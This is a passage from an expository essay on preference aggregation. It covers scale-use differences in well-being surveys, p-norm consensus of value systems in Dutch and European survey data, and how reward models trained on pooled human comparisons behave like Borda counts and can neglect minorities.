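In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) measured how differently 3,358 online workers in the United States used response scales. They asked 18 calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone, such as how dark a circle is on a scale from 0 to 100. Some people's answers were higher overall than others', with a standard deviation of 7.87 points. People also differed in how widely they spread their answers. On a measure where 1 is average, 95% of people fell between 0.4 and 1.6, so a person at the top of that range would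 report a gap four times as large as a person at the bottom would for the same real difference.

These habits also seem to affect how people rate their own lives. Respondents who gave higher ratings to circles and other visual objects tended to rate their own well-being higher, though the correlation was only 0.12. When respondents answered again, typically seven weeks later, about half the variation in shifts and nearly 90% of the variation in spreads persisted. Age, income and other background characteristics explained only 7% of the variation in shifts and 14% in spreads, so an evaluator can't correct for much of the variation by adjusting for them.

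Averaging over a large sample removes some of the error, because individual shifts cancel out if they are random. But people who spread their answers more widely in effect get more weight in a mean, which biases it if their well-being also differs from other people's. Correcting for scale use made little difference to how life satisfaction varied with background characteristics, but it changed several of the results for anxiety. Correcting for both scale use and response errors reduced the variance in well-being between people by more than half.

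Some people use only a few focal numbers on the scale. Barrington-Leigh (2024) finds that these respondents affect a large share of the variation in life satisfaction answers, and that education and, to a lesser extent, income predict who answers this way. This helps explain why education had appeared to do little for life satisfaction, or even to reduce it, once researchers adjusted for income.

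Scaling each person's answers to the same variance would remove differences in spread, but Benjamin and colleagues point out that this also removes real differences. Someone who rates every norm between 45 and 55 may use numbers cautiously, or may not care much which norm the company adopts. Calibration questions can help distinguish these cases, but only if people agree about the true answer. Asking Ana and Ben to rate how dark a circle is should work reasonably well. If they were instead asked how seriously a company invades privacy by scanning messages, the correction would treat their disagreement about privacy as a difference in how they use numbers.

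### When a rough comparison is enough

Imperfect comparisons can still be informative. The Happier Lives Institute's review concludes that differences in how people use rating scales are usually too small to change whether an effect appears positive or negative, though it notes that researchers have questioned the methods for measuring these differences. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) examines the related assumption that each step on a scale is equally large. It replicated over 40,000 estimates from more than 80 economics papers and found that mild departures from equal steps rarely changed an effect's direction but made the relative sizes of effects unreliable. A survey might therefore show that alerts make parents feel safer and teenagers feel less private without showing whether the parents' gain outweighs the teenagers' loss.

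Harsanyi thought that philosophers and economists had exaggerated the difficulty of comparing people's ordinary pleasures and misfortunes. He granted that we often misjudge other people, especially those from very different backgrounds, but a mistaken judgement can still be meaningful. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* proposes a common unit, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. This would give comparisons a definite meaning, but people who notice finer differences would count for more.

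Many decisions don't require an exact unit. *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (Sen, 1970) develops a position between full comparability and none. In Sen's example, we can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, even if we can't say how much less. On the original scores, when the policy changes from no alerts to alerting parents, Ana loses 4 of her points and Ben gains 8 of his. Alerting parents has the higher total as long as one of Ana's points is worth less than two of Ben's. If everyone agrees that one of her points is worth between half and one and a half of his, they can choose alerting parents without settling on an exact number.

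The results of Benjamin and colleagues suggest roughly how reliable that conclusion would be if Ana and Ben had used the same survey scale. Suppose only their use of the scale were in doubt, and their spreads were independent and followed the normal curve that the researchers fitted. The result would be reversed if Ben spread his answers more than twice as much as Ana did, and the chance of that would be about 7%. If Ben's gain had been 5 points instead of 8, the chance of a reversal would have been about 30%, and an evaluator would have had good reason to report that the norms were too close to rank.

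## How the aggregation rule changes a group's verdict in survey data

Ana, Ben and Cleo could meet and agree on what their grades mean, but a municipality that consults hundreds of residents usually has only their answers. In *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024) computed group value systems from answers to a Dutch consultation on energy policy and a survey of 34 European countries. They combine people's interpretations of values in one calculation and their preferences between values in another. Both depend on a chosen number, p, and in the European data the choice of p can change which value ranks first.

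### The consensus as the nearest point

The consensus is the set of numbers that lies closest to everyone's answers, where the distance is

distance = (sum over all people and values of weight × |person's answer − consensus|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The number p sets how much large gaps count relative to small ones. With p = 1, a gap of 4 counts as much as four gaps of 1, and with p = 2 it counts as much as sixteen. As p grows, the result depends more on the largest gap, until at p = ∞ it depends only on that gap and people's weights have no effect.

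Suppose five people rank privacy among five values, and place it first, first, first, second and fifth.

| Consensus position | Sum of gaps | Sum of squared gaps | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 17 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 17 | 2 |

The consensus rank for privacy is 1 (the median) with p = 1, 2 (the mean) with p = 2, and 3 (halfway between the extremes) with p = ∞. Four of the five people rank privacy first or second, but with p = ∞ a single dissenter moves it to the middle.

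The formula handles each value separately, so its result doesn't depend on whether the large gaps all fall on one person. Starting with the columns of a score table has the same drawback.

### Distance and welfare

Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian and p = ∞ egalitarian, following González-Pachón and Romero. The utilitarian label is correct if people lose the same amount of welfare with each step between their own position and the consensus. If they lose welfare in proportion to the square of that gap, p = 2 is the utilitarian choice, because its consensus is the mean, which gives the highest total welfare. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues define utility by squared gaps and maximise total utility, yet they suggest that the result could be considered egalitarian.

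*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) instead measures the utility of outcomes, as a weighted sum of their features. If everyone's weights are on a common scale, choosing the outcome that scores highest under the stakeholders' mean weights maximises total utility, so "utilitarian" again corresponds to p = 2.

The gap between someone's ranking and the group's is a poor measure of welfare. A resident whose ranking is far from the consensus may still get the energy policy they wanted. The egalitarian label seems to fit worse than the utilitarian one, because the principle behind it, which Lera-Leri and colleagues take from John Rawls, gives priority to whoever is worst off. At p = ∞, the method gives priority to whoever has the most unusual opinion about a single value, even if that person is rich, and gives no extra influence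 to a poor resident with average opinions.

### An energy consultation in Friesland

In April and May 2020, the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked residents what they found important in future energy policy decisions. The 1,376 participants divided 100 points between six options, which 45 citizens had helped to develop, and could write down why they supported each one. In *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*, Siebert, Liscio and colleagues inferred value systems from these answers. Four annotators marked words that referred to values and agreed on a list of 18 values. The researchers kept the five mentioned at least 250 times: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

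Siebert and colleagues rank a person's values by starting with a table of which values are relevant to which options. A value's score is the total number of points the person gave to the options it is relevant to. The person's written reasons can override the table, and they also break ties. For example, if someone's points seem to favour cost-effectiveness over leadership, but their reason for an option mentions only leadership, cost-effectiveness no longer counts as relevant to that option for that person.

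This procedure favors cost-effectiveness at first, because the initial table lists it as relevant to all six options and leadership as relevant to only three. Before the written reasons are taken into account, cost-effectiveness therefore ranks first or joint first for every participant, whatever they chose.

The inferred rankings are also uncertain. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) report that only 876 participants gave any written reason. Their method scored 63% against one human evaluator, 51% against the other, and 71% on a measure that used both.

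Lera-Leri and colleagues combined 795 of these value systems, weighting each person equally. The table shows the consensus rank of each value, where 1 is the most important.

| | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 10 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 2.00 | 2.14 | 2.74 | 3.00 |
| Nature and landscape | 2.00 | 2.53 | 2.89 | 3.00 |
| Leadership | 3.00 | 2.90 | 2.99 | 3.00 |
| Cooperation | 3.00 | 2.90 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
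| Self-determination | 3.00 | 2.91 | 2.99 | 3.00 |

Differences of up to 0.05 count as ties. At p = 1, cost-effectiveness and nature tie for first, and the other three values tie behind them. From p = 2 to p = 10, cost-effectiveness leads, nature is second and the other three still tie. At p = ∞, all five values tie.

That last result contains almost no information about the residents. A value ends up at 3 whenever at least one person ranks it first and at least one ranks it fifth. Five people are enough to put all five values at 3, provided no two of them share a first choice or a last choice. The other 790 could then rank the values in any order without changing the result.

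Aggregation works less well for the interpretations. Each person's interpretations form a grid of ones and zeros that records whether each value is relevant to each option. At p = 1, every entry in the consensus grid is 0, so no value counts as relevant to any option. At p = ∞, every entry is 0.5, because for each value and option, at least one person considers the value relevant and at least one other does not. If a municipality used either grid to score the six options, they would all tie.

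The zeros at p = 1 seem to come from counting a value as rejected when a resident did not mention it. The highest entry in the mean grid is 0.45, for leadership as a reason to let the municipality take charge. The annotators found leadership in 349 of the reasons for that option, which is 44% of 795, and other entries match the number of mentions about as closely. Most people mention one or two values when they explain a choice, and they explain only the options they gave points to. So it is unsurprising that no value reached a majority for any option, and this is little evidence that residents think values are irrelevant to energy policy.

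The mean grid is more informative. If the five values count equally, municipal leadership totals 0.79 and residents generating their own energy totals 0.78. Large-scale generation in a few places follows with 0.52, and the other three options get 0.26 or less. This ranking is close to the one from the points participants gave directly, so the totals add little information. But the individual entries show that people support the top two options for different reasons. About 45% of participants cite leadership for the first, and 40% cite self-determination for the second.

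### Two values in 34 countries

The second dataset comes from the European Values Study, a large survey of attitudes. Lera-Leri and colleagues treat each country as one member of the group and consider two values, religiosity and permissiveness. A country's preference for religiosity is the share of respondents who say religion is important in their lives, from 0.22 in Czechia to 0.94 in Georgia. Its preference for permissiveness is the remaining share. The interpretations, meaning how far a practice promotes each value, come from attitudes towards divorce and towards same-sex couples as parents, on a scale from -1 to 1. Lera-Leri and colleagues use religious respondents' attitudes as a proxy for how far each practice promotes religiosity, and the other respondents' attitudes for permissiveness.

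These measures are crude. An atheist who disapproves of divorce counts as someone who prefers permissiveness. Approving of a practice is also different from thinking it promotes a value. Religious Danes score 0.53 on divorce, so in the model divorce promotes religiosity in Denmark. *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, describes the case as a simplified illustration and disclaims any realistic insight into European values. The case still shows clearly what the settings do.

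In the table, religiosity ranks above permissiveness if its figure is over 0.5. The last two rows combine the two interpretations of each practice, weighted by the preferences in the second row.

| | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religiosity, equal country weights | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.548 | 0.580 |
| Religiosity, population weights | 0.444 | 0.495 | 0.521 | 0.580 |
| Same-sex parents, population weights | 0.11 | -0.03 | -0.07 | -0.12 |
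| Divorce, population weights | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

With equal weights, religiosity comes first at every p shown. With population weights, permissiveness comes first at p = 1 and p = 2, because populous countries such as Germany, France and Great Britain are less religious. Religiosity comes first from p = 3 upwards. The verdict on same-sex parents changes sooner, from positive at p = 1 to slightly negative at p = 2, even though permissiveness ranks first at both. Approval of divorce is the only verdict that stays the same in every setting in the table.

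Some of these results are less reliable than their three decimal places suggest. The 2022 study lists figures for all 34 countries, 17 below 0.5 and 17 above it. The closest to the middle are Lithuania at 0.48 and Russia at 0.51. With equal weights and p = 1, any value between these two gives the same total distance. The algorithm returned 0.504, but 0.49 would have been just as good and would have put permissiveness first.

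At p = ∞, the figure of 0.58 is the midpoint between Georgia and Czechia. Those two countries have about 2% of the total population, but the other 32 could change their views considerably without affecting the result. Similarly, non-religious people in Azerbaijan (-0.85) and Iceland (0.70) determine the group's value for how far same-sex parenthood promotes permissiveness. The midpoint of their scores is slightly negative, so the group's interpretation of permissiveness counts against same-sex parents.

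The population-weighted mean, 49.5%, is the easiest figure to interpret because it is roughly the share of all people in the 34 countries who consider religion important. It is close enough to half that it is probably best read as a tie. The difference between 0.444 at p = 1 and 0.580 at p = ∞ is harder to treat as negligible.

### Who sets p and the weights

Lera-Leri and colleagues leave the choice of p to the decision-maker. One of the two aids they offer is the transition point, the value of p at which the consensus is equally far from the results for p = 1 and p = ∞. It is about 3 in the Dutch data and between 2 and 3 in the European data. A p below the transition point counts as leaning utilitarian and a p above it as leaning egalitarian, so the same p can have different labels in different datasets, or even for the preferences and interpretations in a single dataset. The transition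 point helps describe how the consensus changes with p, but it gives no moral reason to choose any particular p.

The other aid is to compare the average and largest gaps between individuals and the consensus. For the Dutch rankings, going from p = 1 to p = ∞ cuts the largest gap from 3 places to 2 and raises the average gap by at most 8%. On those figures p = ∞ looks like a good trade-off, although it produces the five-way tie.

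Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, match p to the kind of decision. They suggest p = 1 for a city budget on which a large and representative share of residents has voted, and p = ∞ for decisions that matter greatly to a small minority, such as replacing stairs with ramps. They also suggest that an intermediate p could make up for low turnout among poorer residents. These suggestions assume that the people who need protection are the ones with unusual value systems. A high p would help a wheelchair user and a resident who opposes all public spending equally. Weighting participants seems a better remedy for low turnout. If poorer residents are half the population but only a quarter of the participants, giving each of them three times the weight of other participants restores the balance, whatever their opinions.

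Another way to choose p is to ask the people themselves. Trevorrow and Ajmeri, in *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, derive p from a European Social Survey question about whether differences in living standards should be small in a fair society. They count agreement as egalitarian and disagreement as utilitarian, which gives p = 2.5. They then use this p to combine countries' preferences between tradition and hedonism. When each country votes for the consensus closest to its own value system, 10 of 23 choose the p = 2.5 consensus, more than choose any of the four alternatives.

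However, a utilitarian could easily agree with the survey statement, because an extra euro usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Agreement also doesn't show how far a group should move towards people with unusual values. Trevorrow and Ajmeri point out that someone in a minority could claim to be egalitarian to gain influence. They also still need a rule for combining people's answers about which rule to use, so they average the results over a range of values of p. In their data the choice hardly matters, since the preference for hedonism stays between 0.63 and 0.65 at every setting they try.

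Wu and Bodhwani argue that population weighting, equal weighting and protecting the worst off express different moral priorities, and that in high-stakes settings the choice among them may need to be justified through public participation or institutions. Whoever makes that choice, an analyst can report the results for several values of p and several sets of weights, as in a sensitivity analysis. For the European study, this would show that the mild approval of divorce does not depend on these choices but the ranking of the two values does.

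### Several agreements within limits

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues let people form groups instead of requiring a single consensus. Each person has a value system and a limit on how far an agreement may depart from it. People connect if their value systems are close enough for both of them. They then repeatedly adjust their value systems towards those of their connections, while being pulled back towards their own starting points. They drop a connection if the other person drifts out of range, and they can form new ones. People who remain connected, directly or through others, end up sharing one value system.

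The agreement within a group is a weighted mean. People resist changes more strongly on values they care about, so each person's influence on how the group interprets a value is proportional to 1/(1 − w)², where w is the weight they give it. The four friends described earlier rated the safety of a private car at 7, 3, 3 and 1, and gave safety weights of 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. If all four accepted one agreement, the car would get about 3.1 for safety, below the plain mean of 3.5, because the second friend cares most. Giving more influence to people who care more seems reasonable, but it also lets people gain influence by exaggerating. Someone who reports a weight of 0.9 has 25 times the influence of someone who reports 0.5.

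Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on the same two sources, with slightly different samples of 876 Dutch participants and 36 countries. In the Dutch data, the tightest limits produced 45 groups, with one large group and many people on their own. Wider limits produced 8, 3 and finally 1. The researchers calculated the limits from the quartiles and maximum of the distances between people's value systems and applied the same limit to everyone, without asking participants how far they would compromise. The groups therefore reflect how similar participants' values are, and it remains unknown which agreements they would accept.

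The researchers report that splitting people into groups gives them substantially higher utilities than a single consensus does. Some improvement is guaranteed, since splitting a group can never lower the total utility when each part chooses its own best agreement. With 876 groups of one, everyone would have a perfect fit, but there would be no agreement. The researchers favour eight groups as a compromise between fit and simplicity.

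In the European data, the middle limit gives two groups. One is mainly Eastern European countries, plus Italy and Portugal, and leans towards religiosity. The other is mostly Western European and leans towards permissiveness. According to the paper, the religious group takes a more favourable view of both divorce and same-sex parents, which is hard to reconcile with the country figures in the 2022 study. There, religious people view same-sex parents negatively in 16 of the 17 countries where most people consider religion important, and positively in 12 of the other 17. The paper probably swapped the two groups' labels.

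### What to do with eight agreements

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues used TOPSIS to rank the six policies for each of the eight Dutch groups, based on the group's agreed value system. The rankings differ widely. The policy of becoming a major supplier of sustainable energy for the Netherlands ranks first in one group and last in another.

They suggest that the municipality could adopt different policies in different areas if members of a group tend to live near one another. That might work for rooftop solar panels, but not for a decision that the municipality can make only once, such as whether to become a major energy supplier. For that kind of decision, somebody has to combine the eight rankings. If every group counted equally, becoming a major supplier would rank best on average, at about 2.9 out of six. Yet participants gave this option the fewest points in the consultation, an average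 of 4.7 out of 100. Weighting groups by size might correct this, but a large group could then outvote all the others, as in an ordinary majority vote.

The conflict with the points also raises doubts about the rankings. Abia Alonso and colleagues observe that a consensus value system need not lead to decisions that people agree on. They propose choosing the consensus whose decisions differ least from those that each person's own value system would support. The Dutch data allow an even simpler check, because participants stated their preferences between the policies directly. If the option that a group's value system ranks first received hardly any points from the group's members, the inferred values are probably wrong or incomplete.

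Grouping participants is already common in consultations of this kind. *PVE and SHAP* lists three main ways of analysing them, including latent class cluster analysis, a statistical method for finding groups with similar patterns of answers. A municipality could use such groups to decide whom to invite to a negotiation, and ask there how much each side is willing to compromise.

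## Reward models as a single alignment score

Lera-Leri and colleagues had to pick a value of p before they could combine people's answers. A company that trains a chatbot on human feedback also combines many people's judgements into one number, but often without deciding on a rule. The company uses raters' choices between pairs of answers to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

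### From comparisons to scores

The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used for values, in which an answer scoring a beats one scoring b in a share eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) of comparisons. Training looks for the scores that minimise a loss, summed over all comparisons:

loss = log(1 + e^(score of the rejected answer − score of the preferred answer))

The loss is close to zero when the preferred answer scores much higher than the other and large when it scores much lower. If 70% of comparisons favour one answer, the average loss is lowest when that answer scores log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than the other, because the model then predicts exactly 70%.

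That gap could come from two very different groups. Every rater may find the choice difficult and pick the first answer 70% of the time, or 70% of raters may always pick the first answer while 30% always pick the second. Training pools the comparisons without using the raters' identities, so the fitted scores are the same in both cases. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that this approach treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of a common truth. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a comparison but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is.

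Training can then make the chatbot give one answer almost every time, even if that answer's score is only modestly higher. In the standard formula, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(k × score), where k sets how strongly training favors high-scoring answers. If the two answers start out equally likely, the first one's probability becomes 70% with k = 1 and 98.6% with k = 5. With k = 5, the 30% of raters who prefer the other answer would hardly ever see it.

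### The Borda count in disguise

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry model fit to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count. The result assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model flexible enough to give each answer any score. At the minimum of the loss, each answer's average predicted win rate must equal its actual average win rate, since otherwise changing its score would reduce the loss. A higher score means a higher average predicted win rate, so the scores rank answers by average win rate, which is also how the Borda count ranks them.

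Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers a, b, c and the other 40% rank them b, c, a. If a first place earns 2 points and a second place earns 1, the totals per 100 raters are 120 for a, 140 for b and 40 for c. Answer b has the highest total, although a majority prefers a to both of the others. The fitted reward model's predicted preference rate is off by about 18 percentage points for every pair, but the model exactly matches each answer's average win rate against the other two.

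| | Raters who agree | Share the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| a is better than b | 60% | 42% |
| a is better than c | 60% | 78% |
| b is better than c | 100% | 82% |

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that a family of models may explain each individual's choices yet contain no model that explains the population's choices.

Some people would welcome b's victory because nobody ranks b last, whereas 40% rank a last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over those with narrower but stronger support. The classic criticism is that this rewards blandness. The rankings alone can't settle which answer is better for people on average. If each rater's favourite is worth 1 to them and their last choice 0, b has the higher average when the majority values it at more than a third, and a does when they value b at less.

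The winner also depends on how often raters see c, which nobody ranks first. If c makes up less than a fifth of the answers the company draws for comparison, a overtakes b. A chatbot that produces many versions of c could therefore change whether a or b wins. Halpern and colleagues describe a weighted loss that gives less influence to near-copies, but somebody has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-copies.

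Data preparation can also change the winner. Many developers replace conflicting labels with the majority's choice before fitting the model. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of others they beat by majority vote. In the example, answer a beats both others and comes first, so an engineer who thought of this step as removing noise would have overruled the 40%.

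Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same link to the Borda count. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* warns that this link may not hold in practice, for instance when developers oversample long or controversial answers.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the fit ranks answers by average utility if people's utilities vary around the average in the same way for every answer, independently and without an unusual distribution. Their example of a failure is a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of these users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and 20% gain 10, including it raises average utility by 1.2, but 80% of comparisons favour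 leaving it out. No method can always recover the average from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving more weight to extreme preferences could itself be dangerous.

### Two axioms that the usual fit violates

The Borda result lets each answer have a score of its own. A real reward model also has to score answers that no rater has seen, so it calculates scores from an answer's features, and changing one score changes others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features and so is each rater's own evaluation. They test methods against two axioms:

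- Pareto optimality is Arrow's unanimity condition, applied to the ranking that the reward produces.
- Pairwise majority consistency applies when a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair. If some weighted sum of the features produces that ranking, the reward must produce it.

They prove that a loss can violate both if it meets two conditions. First, giving the preferred and rejected answers equal scores must not minimise the loss. Second, the loss must be either strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing as the rejected answer's score rises relative to the preferred answer's. The Bradley-Terry loss meets both conditions.

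A numerical example illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose answers differ in detail and accuracy, both measured relative to answer C. Two thirds of raters score an answer by adding its detail to three times its accuracy. The other third consider only detail and prefer less of it.

| | Detail | Accuracy | Majority's score | Minority's score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 5 | -2 | 0.94 |
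| B | 1 | 1 | 4 | -1 | 0.47 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near-copy of C | -0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | -0.01 |

The raters split two to one on every pair among A, B and C, so the loss is lowest when the three rewards are evenly spaced. Because the answers are evenly spaced in detail but not in accuracy, the fit gives detail a weight of about 0.47 and accuracy none, although the majority cares most about accuracy. Ge and colleagues then add a near-copy of each answer. Every disputed comparison now counts four times, and the fitted weights barely change. Everyone prefers the near-copy of C to C itself, because it is slightly more accurate and slightly less detailed, but its reward is lower. A weighted sum of the features could produce the majority's complete ranking, so the fit violates the second axiom as well.

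Ge and colleagues show that any linear rule that looks only at majority preferences must violate Pareto optimality for some raters. Their own rule fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the answer with the most majority wins among those that a linear reward could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. This rule satisfies both axioms, but it requires the majority's preference on each pair, which companies would have to estimate from sparse data. It also assumes that a weighted sum of the features can reproduce every rater's ranking. They present the work as theory and don't claim that their rule trains better chatbots.

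More flexible reward models can fail as well. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, extend the Pareto failure to polynomials of any fixed degree and to neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width, if their parameters are bounded. They treat principles as the voters, so an answer can be both less helpful and more toxic than another and still get the higher reward. Principles seem a better choice of voters here than a crowd of raters, who will rarely be unanimous. The theorems show that datasets causing this failure exist for each size of model, but they don't show that such datasets are common.

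Hollender and Kraiczy also find that, under suitable assumptions, a linear reward regains Pareto optimality if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the two answers are the same distance apart in every pair. Majority consistency can still fail. Developers have some control over which comparisons they collect, but covering thousands of features evenly would be difficult.

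*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) lets each answer's score depart from the weighted sum and looks for the smallest total departure that satisfies the axioms. These adjustments can't carry over to new answers, so a second version also reduces the unadjusted weighted sum's violations of the axioms. On a dataset of real preferences about deliberation, that version had 16% fewer violations than an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry fit.

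### One accuracy for two groups

Developers often judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of new comparisons in which it scores the rater's preferred answer higher. *PEBS* (2026) trained a pooled model on PRISM, a public collection of feedback. The full sample had 26,876 comparisons by 1,391 people from 75 countries. The study trained the model on comparisons from 1,113 of these people and tested it on 5,402 comparisons from the other 278. The model was right 64% of the time, which is clearly better than chance, but its accuracy could still differ greatly between groups.

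The earlier example with answers a, b and c shows how. The Borda ranking is b, a, c, and the majority's own ranking is a, b, c. If raters compare all pairs equally often, the accuracies are:

| Ranking by reward | The 60% | The 40% | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, a, c | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| a, b, c | 100% | 33% | 73% |

A developer who chose between two reward models by pooled accuracy would pick the one that is usually wrong about the minority. In this case, the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit treats the groups more equally than choosing by pooled accuracy would.

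*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studies hate-speech classifiers and reports results for majority and minority annotators separately. When annotators disagreed about a post, about 70% of the predictions matched the majority's label and only 30% matched any annotator in the minority. Some gap was inevitable because a single label can't match both sides. These results are for classifiers, not reward models, but *PAFO* (2026) describes a similar tendency in reward models, which learn mainly the majority's preferences when the majority supplies most of the data.

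*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) found that every reward model it tested gave significantly different average scores to different demographic groups. For one of the fairest models, the difference was significant for 24 of 28 pairs of groups. However, different averages don't show that a model predicts one group's preferences less accurately.

Pooled rankings of whole chatbots may also represent individual users poorly. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) fitted a separate Bradley-Terry ranking of language models for each of 115 users. On average, these rankings had a correlation of only 0.04 with the pooled ranking. With Elo ratings, another way to score pairwise comparisons, the average correlation was 0.43. This large difference suggests that the individual rankings are noisy, so 0.04 probably exaggerates how much users disagree with the pooled ranking.

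### How much average welfare a score can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask whether training on pooled comparisons at least serves people well on average. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that average utility could be as low as half the highest possible.

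In this model, everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person compares answers according to their own Bradley-Terry model. The parameter β sets how reliably people choose the answer they prefer. With β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time, while someone who values them at 0.1 and 0 does so 62% of the time. The first preference is ten times as strong, but it moves the choice rate only about four times as far from 50%.

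Suppose 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. With β = 5, every comparison then comes out almost exactly even. The special answer has an average utility of 0.2 and the others 0.08, but a method that sees one anonymous comparison per person has no way to find it. Gölz and colleagues use this construction to prove that every such method has a distortion of at least

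(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about 2.5 for β = 5. If the company places no limit on how far training can change the chatbot, the usual reward-model method has a distortion above this bound but no higher than its square, about 6.4.

Companies normally limit how much training can change the chatbot, and the guarantee then gets much worse. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which most comparisons involve an answer c that the chatbot hardly ever gives. The scores of a and b then depend mainly on their comparisons with c. A tiny minority that loves b can push b's score above a's, even though a is far better for people on average. Training can't make c common enough to matter, so it moves nearly all the probability to b. In such cases, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. The example relies on comparing answers very unlike the chatbot's usual ones, and Gölz and colleagues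 leave open how bad the distortion can get when the compared answers come from the chatbot itself.

### Alternatives and their costs

Maximal lotteries achieve the lowest distortion possible in this model. A maximal lottery gives each answer a probability so that no other set of probabilities would win more than half of the comparisons against it. Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea by training versions of the chatbot against each other, and it keeps the same distortion guarantee when the company limits how far the chatbot can change.

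When the majority's preferences form a cycle, as Ana, Ben and Cleo's do, the lottery divides the probability between the options. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) trained a language model on cyclic preferences between three colours, and the model named each about 33% of the time. This randomness is a drawback when the question is whether to alert a teenager's parents, because two families in the same situation could get different treatment. The lottery also gives a minority's preferred alternative no probability when one answer beats all the others. In the example of the 60% and the 40%, it always selects answer a, which the minority ranks last, even though the lottery has the best worst-case average.

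A worst-group objective protects minorities more directly. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) argued that a single reward can't align a model with diverse preferences, and proposed maximising the reward of the worst-off group. If each person's first, second and third choices are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, the best policy for the example by this measure gives a one third of the time and b two thirds of the time. Both groups then get 0.67 on average. Always giving b would leave the majority with 0.5.

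Like any worst-off rule, this calculation assumes that reward levels are comparable between the groups. Bradley-Terry fits don't provide comparable levels, because the loss depends only on differences between scores. Developers also have to identify the groups. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that people's preferences may not fall into stable groups, and that group membership can be ambiguous or proprietary.

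Other researchers train a separate reward model for each group. *PAFO* starts with the pooled model and trains it further on a minority's comparisons, which requires group labels in the training data. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses only the comparisons where the minority disagrees with a general reward model. This uses scarce data efficiently, but the selected comparisons may include a disproportionate share of careless answers. *MiCRo* (2025) fits a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, each representing a part of the population. Separate reward models help only where people can receive different answers.

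Personal reward models may work least well for people with unpopular opinions, who most need them. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models of individual annotators were more accurate for people whose opinions were popular, and that having more training examples from a person made no significant difference. Halpern and colleagues also mention the concern that personalisation could narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe.

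Siththaranjan and colleagues keep one model but have it estimate a range of scores for each answer. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets of judgments scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Scoring answers by the bottom of their estimated range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. This method helps against dangerous answers, but it would also lower the score of the Pell Grant information, which most users dislike and a minority badly needs.

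Developers could also collect at least two comparisons from each person and record which ones came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues report that in some linear models, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how preferences are distributed across the population, but one is not. This result depends on the model being right. Developers could then calculate the effects of several aggregation rules before choosing one.

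## Where a single alignment score misleads

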